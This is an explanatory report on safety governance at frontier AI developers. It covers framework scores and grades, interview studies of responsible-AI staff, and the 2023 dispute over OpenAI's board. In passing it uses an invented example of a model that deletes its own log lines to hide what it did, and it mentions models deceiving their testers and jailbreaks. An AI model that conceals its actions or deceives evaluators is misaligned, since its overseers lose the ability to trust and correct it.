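G42 scored zero on risk culture and 90 percent on speaking up. It describes defined channels for reporting security incidents and policy breaches, lets employees report anonymously, and promises to deal with reports promptly. Anthropic also scored 90 percent on speaking up. Its staff can report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about the officer's own conduct can go to the board. Anthropic also promised to protect people who report breaches from retaliation, and not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people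 from raising safety concerns in public. Microsoft and xAI each scored 75 percent. Seven companies scored 10 percent or less in the scoring table (eight in the accompanying text), and Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon were among those that scored zero.

None of this affects the totals much. The criterion on speaking up is a third of the culture score, culture is a tenth of governance, and governance is a quarter of the whole, so the criterion counts for less than 1 percent of the final mark. A company that went from no protection to exemplary protection would gain about 0.8 points.

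### Who decides at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three safety bodies, the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.) Stelling and colleagues show that version 3.0 replaced all three names with the phrase "appropriate governance function". The councils may still do the same work, but outsiders can no longer tell which one should have reviewed a given model, so they can't ask that council for an explanation.

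Google DeepMind has since issued version 3.1, dated April 17, 2026. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026, still found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. They recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit. The published evidence suggests that Google's executives make the final decision on deployment by default.

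Meta replaced its framework in April 2026. Under the new one, staff reports about breaches of the framework go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta also says it will publish a report with each frontier release explaining why it considered the remaining risks acceptable, which would give outsiders an account to question. However, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute noted that Meta's board has no specified power over deployment decisions, which seems to leave those decisions with management.

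A decision-maker is even harder to identify in xAI's framework, which dates from August 2025. One of the institute's reviewers found no defined decision-making authority in it and no advisory, audit or oversight body. It also lacks a procedure that connects a dangerous test result to the decision whether to release. If a model crossed one of xAI's thresholds, employees could not learn from the framework who had to act.

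Amazon and Microsoft do not appear in the institute's Index, so the best evidence on them is the version of each framework that Stelling and colleagues scored. Amazon's is unusually specific about reporting. When a model exceeds a Critical Capability Threshold, the team that ran the test reports to the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. This gives some protection, because the security officer and legal counsel have no model to launch. But only a result above a threshold triggers a report, so deleted log lines would not. Amazon scored zero for both board oversight and internal audit, so senior executives appear to make the final decision.

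Microsoft scored 90 percent for how well it describes its governance to outsiders, the highest of the twelve companies. Designated executives make the decisions, the company reviews its framework every six months, and internal auditors can look at the process. Microsoft also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but the researchers found the duties poorly defined. Its total governance score was only 25 percent because it described no risk committee, no standing group to challenge the executives and hardly any role for the board.

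These five companies are typical. Stelling and colleagues found that final authority usually rests with executive leadership, and that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" when describing a pause, the most expensive step. Under such wording, an executive who decides not to pause breaks no commitment. A forum, in Bovens's sense, could still ask for an explanation, but it would have no agreed standard for judging the answer.

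### A second set of grades

The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade the nine companies in its Index from A to F. The institute's staff assembled evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, mostly from public documents and news reports, and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Reviewers graded the domains they knew about and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades. No company got more than a C+ overall.

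Two of the domains relate to responsibility inside the company. "Safety Frameworks" covers who owns risks and who oversees them, along with the technical content of the documents. Three of the four indicators in "Governance & Accountability" are about whistleblowing, and the fourth covers the company's legal structure and mandate, so the domain overlaps less with "Safety Frameworks" than its name suggests. The table shows both grades beside the governance scores from Stelling and colleagues.

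| Company | Governance score, from framework text | Safety Frameworks grade | Governance & Accountability grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | 25% | not graded | not graded |
| Amazon | 21% | not graded | not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Meta | 15% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C | C- |

Anthropic and OpenAI rank first and second in every column. Google DeepMind has the lowest score of the seven on governance text, but the institute's reviewers placed it third of nine. xAI is slightly ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta on governance text but well behind them in both sets of grades. This is partly because the reviewers judged more than governance text. They also saw survey answers, which Google DeepMind supplied and xAI did not, and they judged Meta by its new framework.

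The agreement at the top is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Future of Life Institute took the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI and drew on evidence SaferAI had gathered. The institute's own reviewers did the grading, but the two assessments share a view of good risk management, so if that view is wrong, both will be wrong in the same direction.

### Two tests of paper against practice

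xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports a model's tests and limits. As Stelling and colleagues point out, xAI had committed itself in its framework to sharing evaluation results. An earlier draft of that framework also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. When xAI published the final version in August, the thresholds were gone. The company also changed "would" to "may" in several places. For example, it had undertaken to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and now said only that it may do so.

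xAI gave no reasons for revising its threshold, and the timing makes an innocent explanation harder to accept, although companies can have good reasons for such changes and early thresholds were often guesses. California could not have fined the company over the missing card because SB 53 was not yet in force. Even now, Stelling and colleagues write, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework.

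The Future of Life Institute's survey asked whether each company had released the same version of its latest flagship model that it had put through its final safety tests. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said that they had. In a milder case, Google DeepMind said that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing, and that the model card summary did not mention them. It explained that it gives such detail in the full reports it writes under its framework, such as the one for Gemini 3.0 Pro, and that it regards that model as its last new flagship for that purpose.

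The changes may well have been harmless, and Google volunteered the information. But its explanation depends on a judgement that Gemini 3.1 Pro was not new enough to need a full report. Google no longer names its councils in the framework, so outsiders can't tell who made that judgement or whether anyone had the standing to disagree.

In the same survey, Google DeepMind was the only company to describe its framework as fully implemented. Anthropic and Meta described theirs as substantially implemented, and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. The institute did not verify these descriptions. A company that reports fuller implementation isn't necessarily more diligent, because a framework with fewer specific commitments is easier to implement in full.

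### What the scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded the presence of commitments, not their quality. A company can earn a high mark for outside audits and then hire an auditor who knows too little to find anything. It can also have sound internal practices and score badly because its lawyers advised it to publish less. The researchers defend their method by arguing that companies ought to publish these practices, and that a low score means the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. That position is reasonable if the question is what a regulator could enforce, but the scores are a poor guide to which company would best handle three odd runs in 200. The Future of Life Institute similarly concedes that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture.

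How much the vague language matters depends on what a framework is for. Terms like "may" and "as appropriate" are sensible if a company uses its framework mainly to learn how to manage risk, because nobody yet knows which measures work. They defeat the purpose of a framework that is supposed to let outsiders hold the company to account. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks suit learning better than accountability, but California and the European Union have built part of their regulation on them.

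Many of the scores are also out of date. The researchers assessed Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten it. Meta has a new framework, Google DeepMind has revised its own, and OpenAI has announced a rewrite. By the institute's evidence cutoff in June, xAI was the only one of the five frontier companies that had neither changed the framework the researchers scored nor announced a rewrite.

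Some of the graders are also advocates. The Future of Life Institute exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, and its panel included Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Both fall under Information Sharing, so they affect the overall grades but not the two columns in the table. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot check whether the campaigners graded more harshly than the professors. The reviewers' specific criticisms are safer to rely on than the letter grades because readers can check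 them, for example by looking in xAI's framework for the name of a decision-making body.

### Counting safety staff

Another way to check the companies' documents against practice is to count the people who work on safety. In March 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. She called her estimate rough, and companies have disclosed too little for a precise one. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked on their safety research teams, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed teams or areas of research without giving headcounts.

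Z.ai's answer also shows how much a count of safety staff depends on the definition of safety work. Its Safety Center works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its rules. The institute's survey distinguished that work from longer-term research, such as studying whether models deceive their testers. Counting everyone who maintains a content filter could give an estimate several times larger than counting only the researchers. Neither estimate would include an engineer on the product team who spends a day a week on safety tests.

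Even a reliable count of safety staff would be little help in establishing who is responsible, because a well-staffed company can still fail to assign anyone to handle a finding. A very small count would be informative, since a company can't assign risks to people it has not hired. The institute's reviewers reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but xAI did not answer the survey, so they relied on what the company and others had made public.

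## What interview studies found about people who do safety and ethics work

Researchers have interviewed employees to learn what happens after someone notices a problem, since frameworks and headcounts show little about this. Most of the people interviewed work on "responsible AI", the industry's umbrella term for fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related concerns. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, the broadest account of this research, synthesizes 161 studies.

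Nine researchers wrote the synthesis, five of them at Microsoft Research. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed studies that gathered evidence from people doing AI work in industry, and they stopped collecting in August 2025. The number of such papers published per year grew from two in 2019 to 49 in 2024.

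Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants each. Only three studies observed people doing their jobs and two ran controlled experiments, so most of this literature records what practitioners say about their employers. All nine researchers had also written papers that met their own criteria, so they know the field well but are not detached from it.

### Progress and recurring obstacles

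In studies published up to 2022, responsible AI work usually depended on a few enthusiasts. Developers came across biases by chance, or began checking for them after talking to a colleague. Studies since 2023 more often describe dedicated jobs, regular fairness tests, internal policies and review committees. At some companies, the quality of people's documentation now counts towards their performance targets. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought AI ethics had become an important issue between the two interviews.

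The obstacles have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. A similar number found that even people assigned to it lack the training they need, and over 100 describe guidance too abstract to use. The complaints are widespread, but these counts don't measure how badly any one company performs. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and may be more frustrated.

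When responsible AI staff complain about priorities, they typically say they have too little time. Product teams set their schedules and budgets, so they can test a system for bias only superficially. Managers resist recommendations that would cost money or delay a launch. Some colleagues choose work that has more resources, and those who stay worry that their reviews are becoming a formality. These problems are worse at start-ups than at large companies, because start-ups are trying to survive and rarely have a dedicated responsible AI team.

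Poor training affects how staff interpret a strange result. The synthesis describes a 2020 study in which data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour.

According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, responsible AI practices last when staff know enough to carry them out, when their personal incentives match the company's priorities, and when checks are part of routines such as product reviews and launch approvals. Companies also need to support contact with outside experts and users. The researchers recommend naming who is responsible for the results, giving those people staff, and specifying who makes the decision when someone raises a concern. Review boards could do part of this, but they are still fairly rare and often lack clear authority.

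The evidence for these conditions is weaker than the evidence for the obstacles. Practitioners can reliably report that they ran out of time, but learning what makes a practice last requires following it for several years. Few studies have done this, and the synthesis calls for more.

### Who was accountable in 2019

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) documented the period when enthusiasts did most of the responsible AI work. In late 2019, the researchers interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. They chose people whose work affected products and left out those who did only research. Fourteen of the 26 worked on responsible AI without a team, and 11 did it on top of their official jobs.

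The researchers sorted the answers into prevalent practices, emerging practices that fewer people described, and the future interviewees hoped for. The table summarises them.

| Question | Prevalent | Emerging | Hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the company act? | After bad press or pressure from regulators | Before harm occurs, through reviews | Early enough to anticipate risks, through company-wide procedures |
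| How does it measure success? | By product performance and revenue | By company-wide frameworks that also assess responsible AI work | By results that include effects on society |
| Who is accountable? | Nobody clearly, because roles are uncertain | Several teams, with some support from management and review boards | Everyone involved in a product, through required checks |
| How does it settle conflicts? | Individuals follow their own values | Company processes exist, but rigid incentives discourage people from dealing with the conflict | Decisions at every level follow the company's stated values |

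One interviewee said that when new topics came up, people asked "Whose job is this?" In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models already on their way to release. Some of those volunteers risked their careers to do it.

Not every emerging practice was an improvement. The last row shows how a company can replace improvised decisions with a formal process that makes conflicts harder to resolve. Interviewees also liked the idea of distributing accountability across several teams, but critics of the three lines model warn that this can leave nobody in charge. The interviews can't settle that disagreement because they didn't measure whether companies with distributed accountability caught more problems.

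Rakova and colleagues then presented their early findings at a machine learning conference workshop, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system, and wanted no other consideration to override that veto. This would give far more people the power to stop a system than any of the frameworks described above would. The participants were self-selected, and the workshop did not test whether a company could work that way.

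### Decoupling

The idea of decoupling comes from a 1977 paper by John Meyer and Brian Rowan. They argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly to look legitimate to outsiders, while everyday work continues much as before. For instance, a school principal may announce a new teaching policy but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

Later research distinguishes two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, staff do not do what the policy requires, as when a company skips its safety reviews. In means–ends decoupling, staff follow the policy, but this has little effect on the outcome it was meant to achieve. For example, a company might hold every safety review and launch the product whatever the reviews find, and it would still pass a compliance audit. Means–ends decoupling is thought to be more common where outcomes are hard to measure, as they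 are in AI ethics.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) looked for decoupling, a gap between stated policy and actual practice, in technology companies. The researchers conducted 25 interviews, most of them with current or former responsible AI staff, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and online seminars. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the sample may leave out people at the most secretive companies.

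Interviewees mostly found their colleagues friendly and willing to help, but lacked the authority to require changes before a launch. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president was willing to support the ethics team if that meant interfering with someone's product launch. Ali and colleagues concluded that policies, practices and outcomes did not match, but they reject the view that all corporate ethics work is for show. Some recommendations changed products, though the results were inconsistent.

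The separation also affected what product staff knew. In a very small, informal survey, the researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible AI. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their own company. In one interview, a director said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because the company was well managed and such issues rarely surfaced. Academics had publicly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias several times, including algorithms from his own part of the business.

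### How staff get a concern acted on

Staff without formal authority have to persuade people. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they try to establish new practices without being given the means by their company. Much of their work is sensemaking, because they have to convince colleagues that an unclear result is a problem and that dealing with it is those colleagues' responsibility.

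One tactic is to describe the concern in product terms. One interviewee, called Kate by the researchers, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics", which she considered loaded. She told product teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product." Engineers already have a routine for handling defects, so a bias result described as a defect fits into it. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees argued that fixing a problem before launch costs much less than fixing it afterwards. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out.

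This tactic makes a concern easier to act on, but it can lose the part that mattered for safety. The evaluator in the invented company, for example, could have told the product team that gaps in the log would make it hard for customers to find faults in their programs. That is true, and the team would probably have acted on it. But the team might simply have blocked the model from editing the log, which would solve the customers' problem without anyone asking why the model deletes evidence of what it did.

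A second tactic is finding allies. An interviewee called Dave, who worked in trust and safety, asked around to learn whose opinion mattered on a product team. He then worked with the team's manager and an engineer who knew the team to decide who should attend the presentation of his results. Another interviewee depended on engineers for help but had to avoid messaging them too often. In the earlier interviews, one person sent screenshots of a system's problematic outputs to influential colleagues to build support.

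Staff can also gain authority from reviews that the company requires. A few people told Ali and colleagues that their companies had introduced compulsory impact assessments at the start of product development. If an assessment classed a product as a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve it. Employees in such a company can get a hearing without personal connections on the product team. Interviewees thought a checklist alone would not correct much but could bring in expert reviewers who would question the team in more depth. Regulation can help in a similar way. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, practitioners often cite legal risk to win support, sometimes before the law has taken effect.

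### When these tactics fail

Many failures were due to timing. Interviewees had good experiences when teams consulted them during early design, when changes were still easy to make. But teams often came to them only after training a model, shortly before the launch, when a serious objection meant rushing to fix the problem or delaying the launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and usually had a deadline to meet.

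Product arguments also work only when safety and product quality require the same thing. Several people told Ali and colleagues about cases where the right answer was to leave AI out of a feature, which is hard to present to a product team as a way to improve its AI feature. Practitioners in other studies warned that appeals to profit tend to produce superficial compliance, since a company persuaded by profit has no reason to continue once safety work stops being profitable.

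Ethics workers put more effort into persuading receptive teams, and sometimes gave up on those that were indifferent or annoyed. This is a sensible use of each worker's limited time, but across the company, the teams that most need scrutiny may get the least.

Frequent reorganisations broke up relationships that ethics workers had spent months building. A doctoral student called James had three managers during a three-month internship at a large technology company. He could not find out what earlier staff had learned, so he risked repeating their projects.

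The loss is probably greater when the person who led the work leaves. Dave had started the AI ethics initiatives at a previous employer. He left because he expected to be the one who would find a serious problem close to a launch and have to report it without protection. He also thought that ethics workers were often too junior for the decisions they had to make. Ali and colleagues do not report what happened to the initiatives after he left, but he presumably took with him his knowledge of who had influence on which team. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in late 2019 had left their organisations by October 2020.

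Neither study followed a specific unresolved concern through such a departure, so the effect is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The next person in a post inherits any finding the company has assigned to that post, but somebody has to rediscover a finding kept only in one employee's memory and contacts.

### Whether the problem is knowledge or power

Many of the 161 studies recommend more training, and *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) supports this. The 40 developers interviewed for it had some authority to intervene in the systems they worked on, but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. Training could help such people notice those decisions.

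Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, disagree with the emphasis on training. They let software engineers describe any ethical concerns they had, rather than asking about a set principle such as fairness, and asked what the engineers felt able to do about them. The evidence comes from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees on five continents, some of them at non-profits, contractors and companies outside the technology industry. Insecure personal circumstances and company incentives limited what the engineers could do, and even relatively powerful engineers often could not get their concerns resolved. The researchers argue that people need power to resolve problems, including collective power, as well as help identifying them.

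A much larger survey suggests that unresolved concerns are common. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on research by scholars at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Of 421 developers surveyed in 2024, over half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Regret is a loose measure, since it can follow a trivial disappointment as well as a serious harm, but the survey does show that many developers continue work they have doubts about.

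The two explanations apply to different people in the invented company. The colleague who repeated the test 50 times needed statistical training, but more training would not have given the evaluator any way to delay the launch. A company that treats every failure as a knowledge problem will offer courses to people like the evaluator, which is easier than giving them authority.

### Promotions, metrics and deadlines

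Many technology companies set a "North Star" metric, a single measure such as revenue or monthly users that every team is supposed to improve. Teams have their own targets beneath it, and managers judge individuals by their contribution. An engineer who spends two weeks investigating a possible harm loses two weeks of measurable progress, whether or not they find anything. Ali and colleagues found that people's promotions could therefore depend on meeting launch deadlines and improving metrics, while careful ethics work earned them little. Someone had once told Dave that persuading the chief executive to make ethics or fairness a North Star metric would change everything.

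Many volunteers at one company could not work out how to describe their responsible AI work in their performance reviews. Other interviewees in the 2019 study said their companies rewarded complex technical solutions whether or not anyone needed them. It is also hard for employees to show that they prevented harm, because there is no incident to point to.

At James's company, the burden of proof fell on people who wanted to slow things down. During his internship, his job was to find evidence that slowing down some activity on a platform would cost the company less than the harm from leaving it alone. He never saw strong enough evidence, partly because the company's data systems were not built to produce it. Without that evidence, the company continued to favour engagement (how much people use the platform), and it did not ask for comparable proof that the faster option was safe.

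A number can help an ethics worker get attention, but product teams may then want to know only whether they have met a threshold. Engineers who received fairness tools asked whether they had to reach 80 percent or 85, when neither the law nor the research offered a clear answer. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that common tools such as model cards give more authority to numbers and so push aside concerns that come from people's lived experience. In the invented company, the committee similarly had a custom of ignoring anomalies below 2 percent, so people compared the rate of deletions with that threshold and did not discuss what the model had done.

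A product manager can sincerely support the ethics team and still choose the deadline, because missing it has immediate consequences for her and ignoring a doubtful result usually has none. The person who raises a concern takes a personal risk by insisting on it. Interviewees considered this risk greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, and several mentioned the researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning.

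### Whether rewards would help

Companies could try to change these incentives by rewarding staff who explain and document their decisions without being asked. Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior*, set out a theory of how that might work. They observe that discussions of AI accountability focus on sanctions, although Bovens's definition refers to consequences, which can include rewards.

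Nguyen and colleagues base their theory on the psychology of motivation. People are more likely to do something for its own sake if it makes them feel competent and free to choose. Nguyen and colleagues propose that rewards for accountable behaviour increase both feelings, while sanctions reduce them. They expect developers with more of this motivation to do more on their own initiative, such as recording why they chose a dataset before anyone demands an explanation.

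The type of reward matters in this theory. Praise for good work supports a developer's sense of competence. A bonus that every developer must pursue to keep up with colleagues creates pressure, which reduces their sense of choice much as a threat does. Making proactive documentation compulsory would also undermine the motivation the scheme was meant to create.

Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of sanctions and looked at practice in cybersecurity. They suggest bug bounties, which are payments to people who find and report faults. In AI, these could include biased data or algorithms, and Twitter, now X, has run such a challenge for bias. A bounty would reward the invented evaluator for finding a problem, but her difficulty began after she had found it. It might still have helped her indirectly, since somebody would have had to judge her report to decide whether to pay.

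The paper describes research in progress and reports no measured effect. The researchers planned to test the theory by giving AI developers written scenarios with and without rewards and sanctions. Even a positive result would show only what developers say they would do in an imagined situation, where no promotion or launch date is at stake.

### The missing studies of frontier developers

Most of the people in these studies worked on fairness and ethics, often in large technology companies, and most of the systems they worked with made predictions or classifications. A limited search found no comparable interview study inside a frontier AI developer, though one may exist. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that researchers still need to study, and says it is unclear whether the older findings apply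 to companies that build large generative models.

Related research has covered other topics. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 31 on improving how models learn from human feedback and none on risks from interactions between several AI systems. They also considered what companies gain from safety research through reputation, regulation and more useful products. These company incentives do not show what a researcher risks by objecting to a launch. The interviews for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) covered "AI safety", but the participants were developers who build software on existing models. They tended to interpret the broad term as specific technical failures.

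Published frameworks leave similar gaps. Stelling and colleagues quote a passage in OpenAI's framework that lets employees request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. Only staff could say whether employees make these requests, or what managers think of those who do.

Some of the older findings probably apply to frontier developers, which also have launch dates, competitors and product teams. These create pressure whether the concern is bias or a model that deletes its own logs. Other findings may not apply, because many people join these companies out of worry about AI risk, so a safety researcher may have allies that a fairness specialist at an advertising company lacks. Frontier developers also have written capability thresholds, which give some test results a formal weight that fairness results seldom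 had. Delaney and colleagues note that all three companies in their study were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but they left the companies' values out of their analysis. It was unclear how those values would affect decisions, and growing financial stakes might make the companies more driven by profit.

Frontier developers would be hard to study through interviews. Non-disclosure agreements already kept people out of the research on larger companies, and colleagues in a small safety team could easily guess who had said what. Until researchers solve these problems, outsiders have to rely mainly on company documents, incident reports and the accounts of people who took part in disputes, many of whom have a reputation or a legal position to protect.

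## OpenAI's board and its power over the chief executive

The fullest public record of such a dispute concerns Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The company's directors dismissed him in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later. Several of the people involved have described the dispute in interviews. Some also testified in 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, so the verdict did not settle whether the testimony about Altman was true.

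### A board that owed nothing to investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and by 2024 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion. Microsoft's share of future profits was capped at 100 times its initial investment, and it got no seat on the nonprofit's board, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote without consulting investors or staff. Their legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI warned investors that the mission came before profit.

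In Bovens's terms, the board was the forum to which Altman answered, and it could impose the most severe consequence a company has. (Anthropic has a different arrangement, in which a separate trust can elect directors.)

Three directors left during 2023 and were not replaced, so the board had six members. Three of them worked for OpenAI, namely Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Because insiders and outsiders held equal numbers of seats, a change in one seat could decide who controlled the board.

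### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors (D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner) voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman as chairman. They told Altman of the decision on a video call and announced publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft found out only minutes before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned that evening.

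On Saturday, investors and executives pressed the board to bring Altman back. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the board had fired him over a breakdown in communication, not over malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Altman came to the office on Sunday for talks, which failed. That night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch.

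Early on Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on November 21, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. According to *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO* (2024), the new board also included Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Bret Taylor, a former Twitter executive, who became chairman. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

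### Why legal power did not hold

OpenAI's directors reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive because the company was about to lose almost all its staff. No court had overturned their vote to remove him, and no investor had the right to.

Money was one reason the staff were willing to leave. OpenAI paid employees partly in equity, and investors were preparing to buy some of it in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. It isn't clear from the signatures how much the money mattered compared with loyalty to Altman or anger at the board. Refusing to sign would also have been conspicuous once most colleagues had signed.

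Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave credible. The letter claimed that Microsoft had jobs for everyone at OpenAI, so the signatories could leave together and continue much the same work for the company that already supplied their computing power. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it could make the board's decision unworkable by offering the staff jobs.

The directors also gave employees little reason to side with them. In their letter, staff complained that the directors had never produced written evidence for their allegations, and claimed that they had told executives the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible statement of the directors' legal duty, which was to the mission and not the business, but it was unlikely to persuade anyone whose job was at stake.

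Control in Grote and colleagues' sense depends on knowledge as well as power, and OpenAI's board had less control than its legal position suggested. Its main sanction was dismissing the chief executive, and the board badly misjudged the consequences of using it. The former directors say they also lacked reliable information about what was happening inside the company.

### What directors say they were not told

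In May 2024, Toner gave her account on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. *OpenAI Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired* reports her saying that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies, and that he had given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes. She also said they had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI has said that Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and that he had no financial interest in it. Taylor and Summers replied that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model that was already available.

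The allegation most relevant to safety involves a joint safety board, through which OpenAI and Microsoft reviewed new models and features before release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an account by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders. According to Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

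If this account is right, the directors wrongly believed that features they were considering had passed a safety review. The discrepancy doesn't show whether Altman deliberately misled them or was misinformed himself. If OpenAI or Microsoft published the joint board's records, readers could at least confirm which features it had approved.

Murati described a similar incident in her 2026 deposition. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Murati was under oath, but she also runs a competing AI company. Her testimony does not confirm Toner's account of GPT-4, but it makes an isolated misunderstanding less likely, because two people have separately accused Altman of misstating whether a safety review was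 complete or necessary.

Altman has not accepted the directors' accusations of dishonesty. When Musk's lawyer raised them at the trial, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of them, according to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

Some of the board's ignorance may have been its own fault. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, spoke to the board about what he had found. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he writes that the board did not know about GPT-4's jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its rules) and had not tried the model. Directors who want to oversee a product's safety can ask for access to it. But using GPT-4 would not have shown them what the joint safety board had approved.

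OpenAI's outside directors lacked the independent ally inside the company that Schuett recommends. They relied on Sutskever, who sat on the board but worked under Altman. Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence and about a year thinking about his concerns, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. An internal auditor who could report directly to the board could have checked the GPT-4 approvals as a routine task, without turning against a superior.

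### The dispute over Toner's seat

In autumn 2023, Altman objected to an academic paper that Toner had co-written, which criticised OpenAI for fuelling AI hype. According to The Decoder, he then allegedly spoke to directors one by one about replacing her. When the directors discussed these conversations with each other, they concluded that he had wrongly claimed some of them wanted her to leave. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative, and saw the discussions as healthy boardroom debate.

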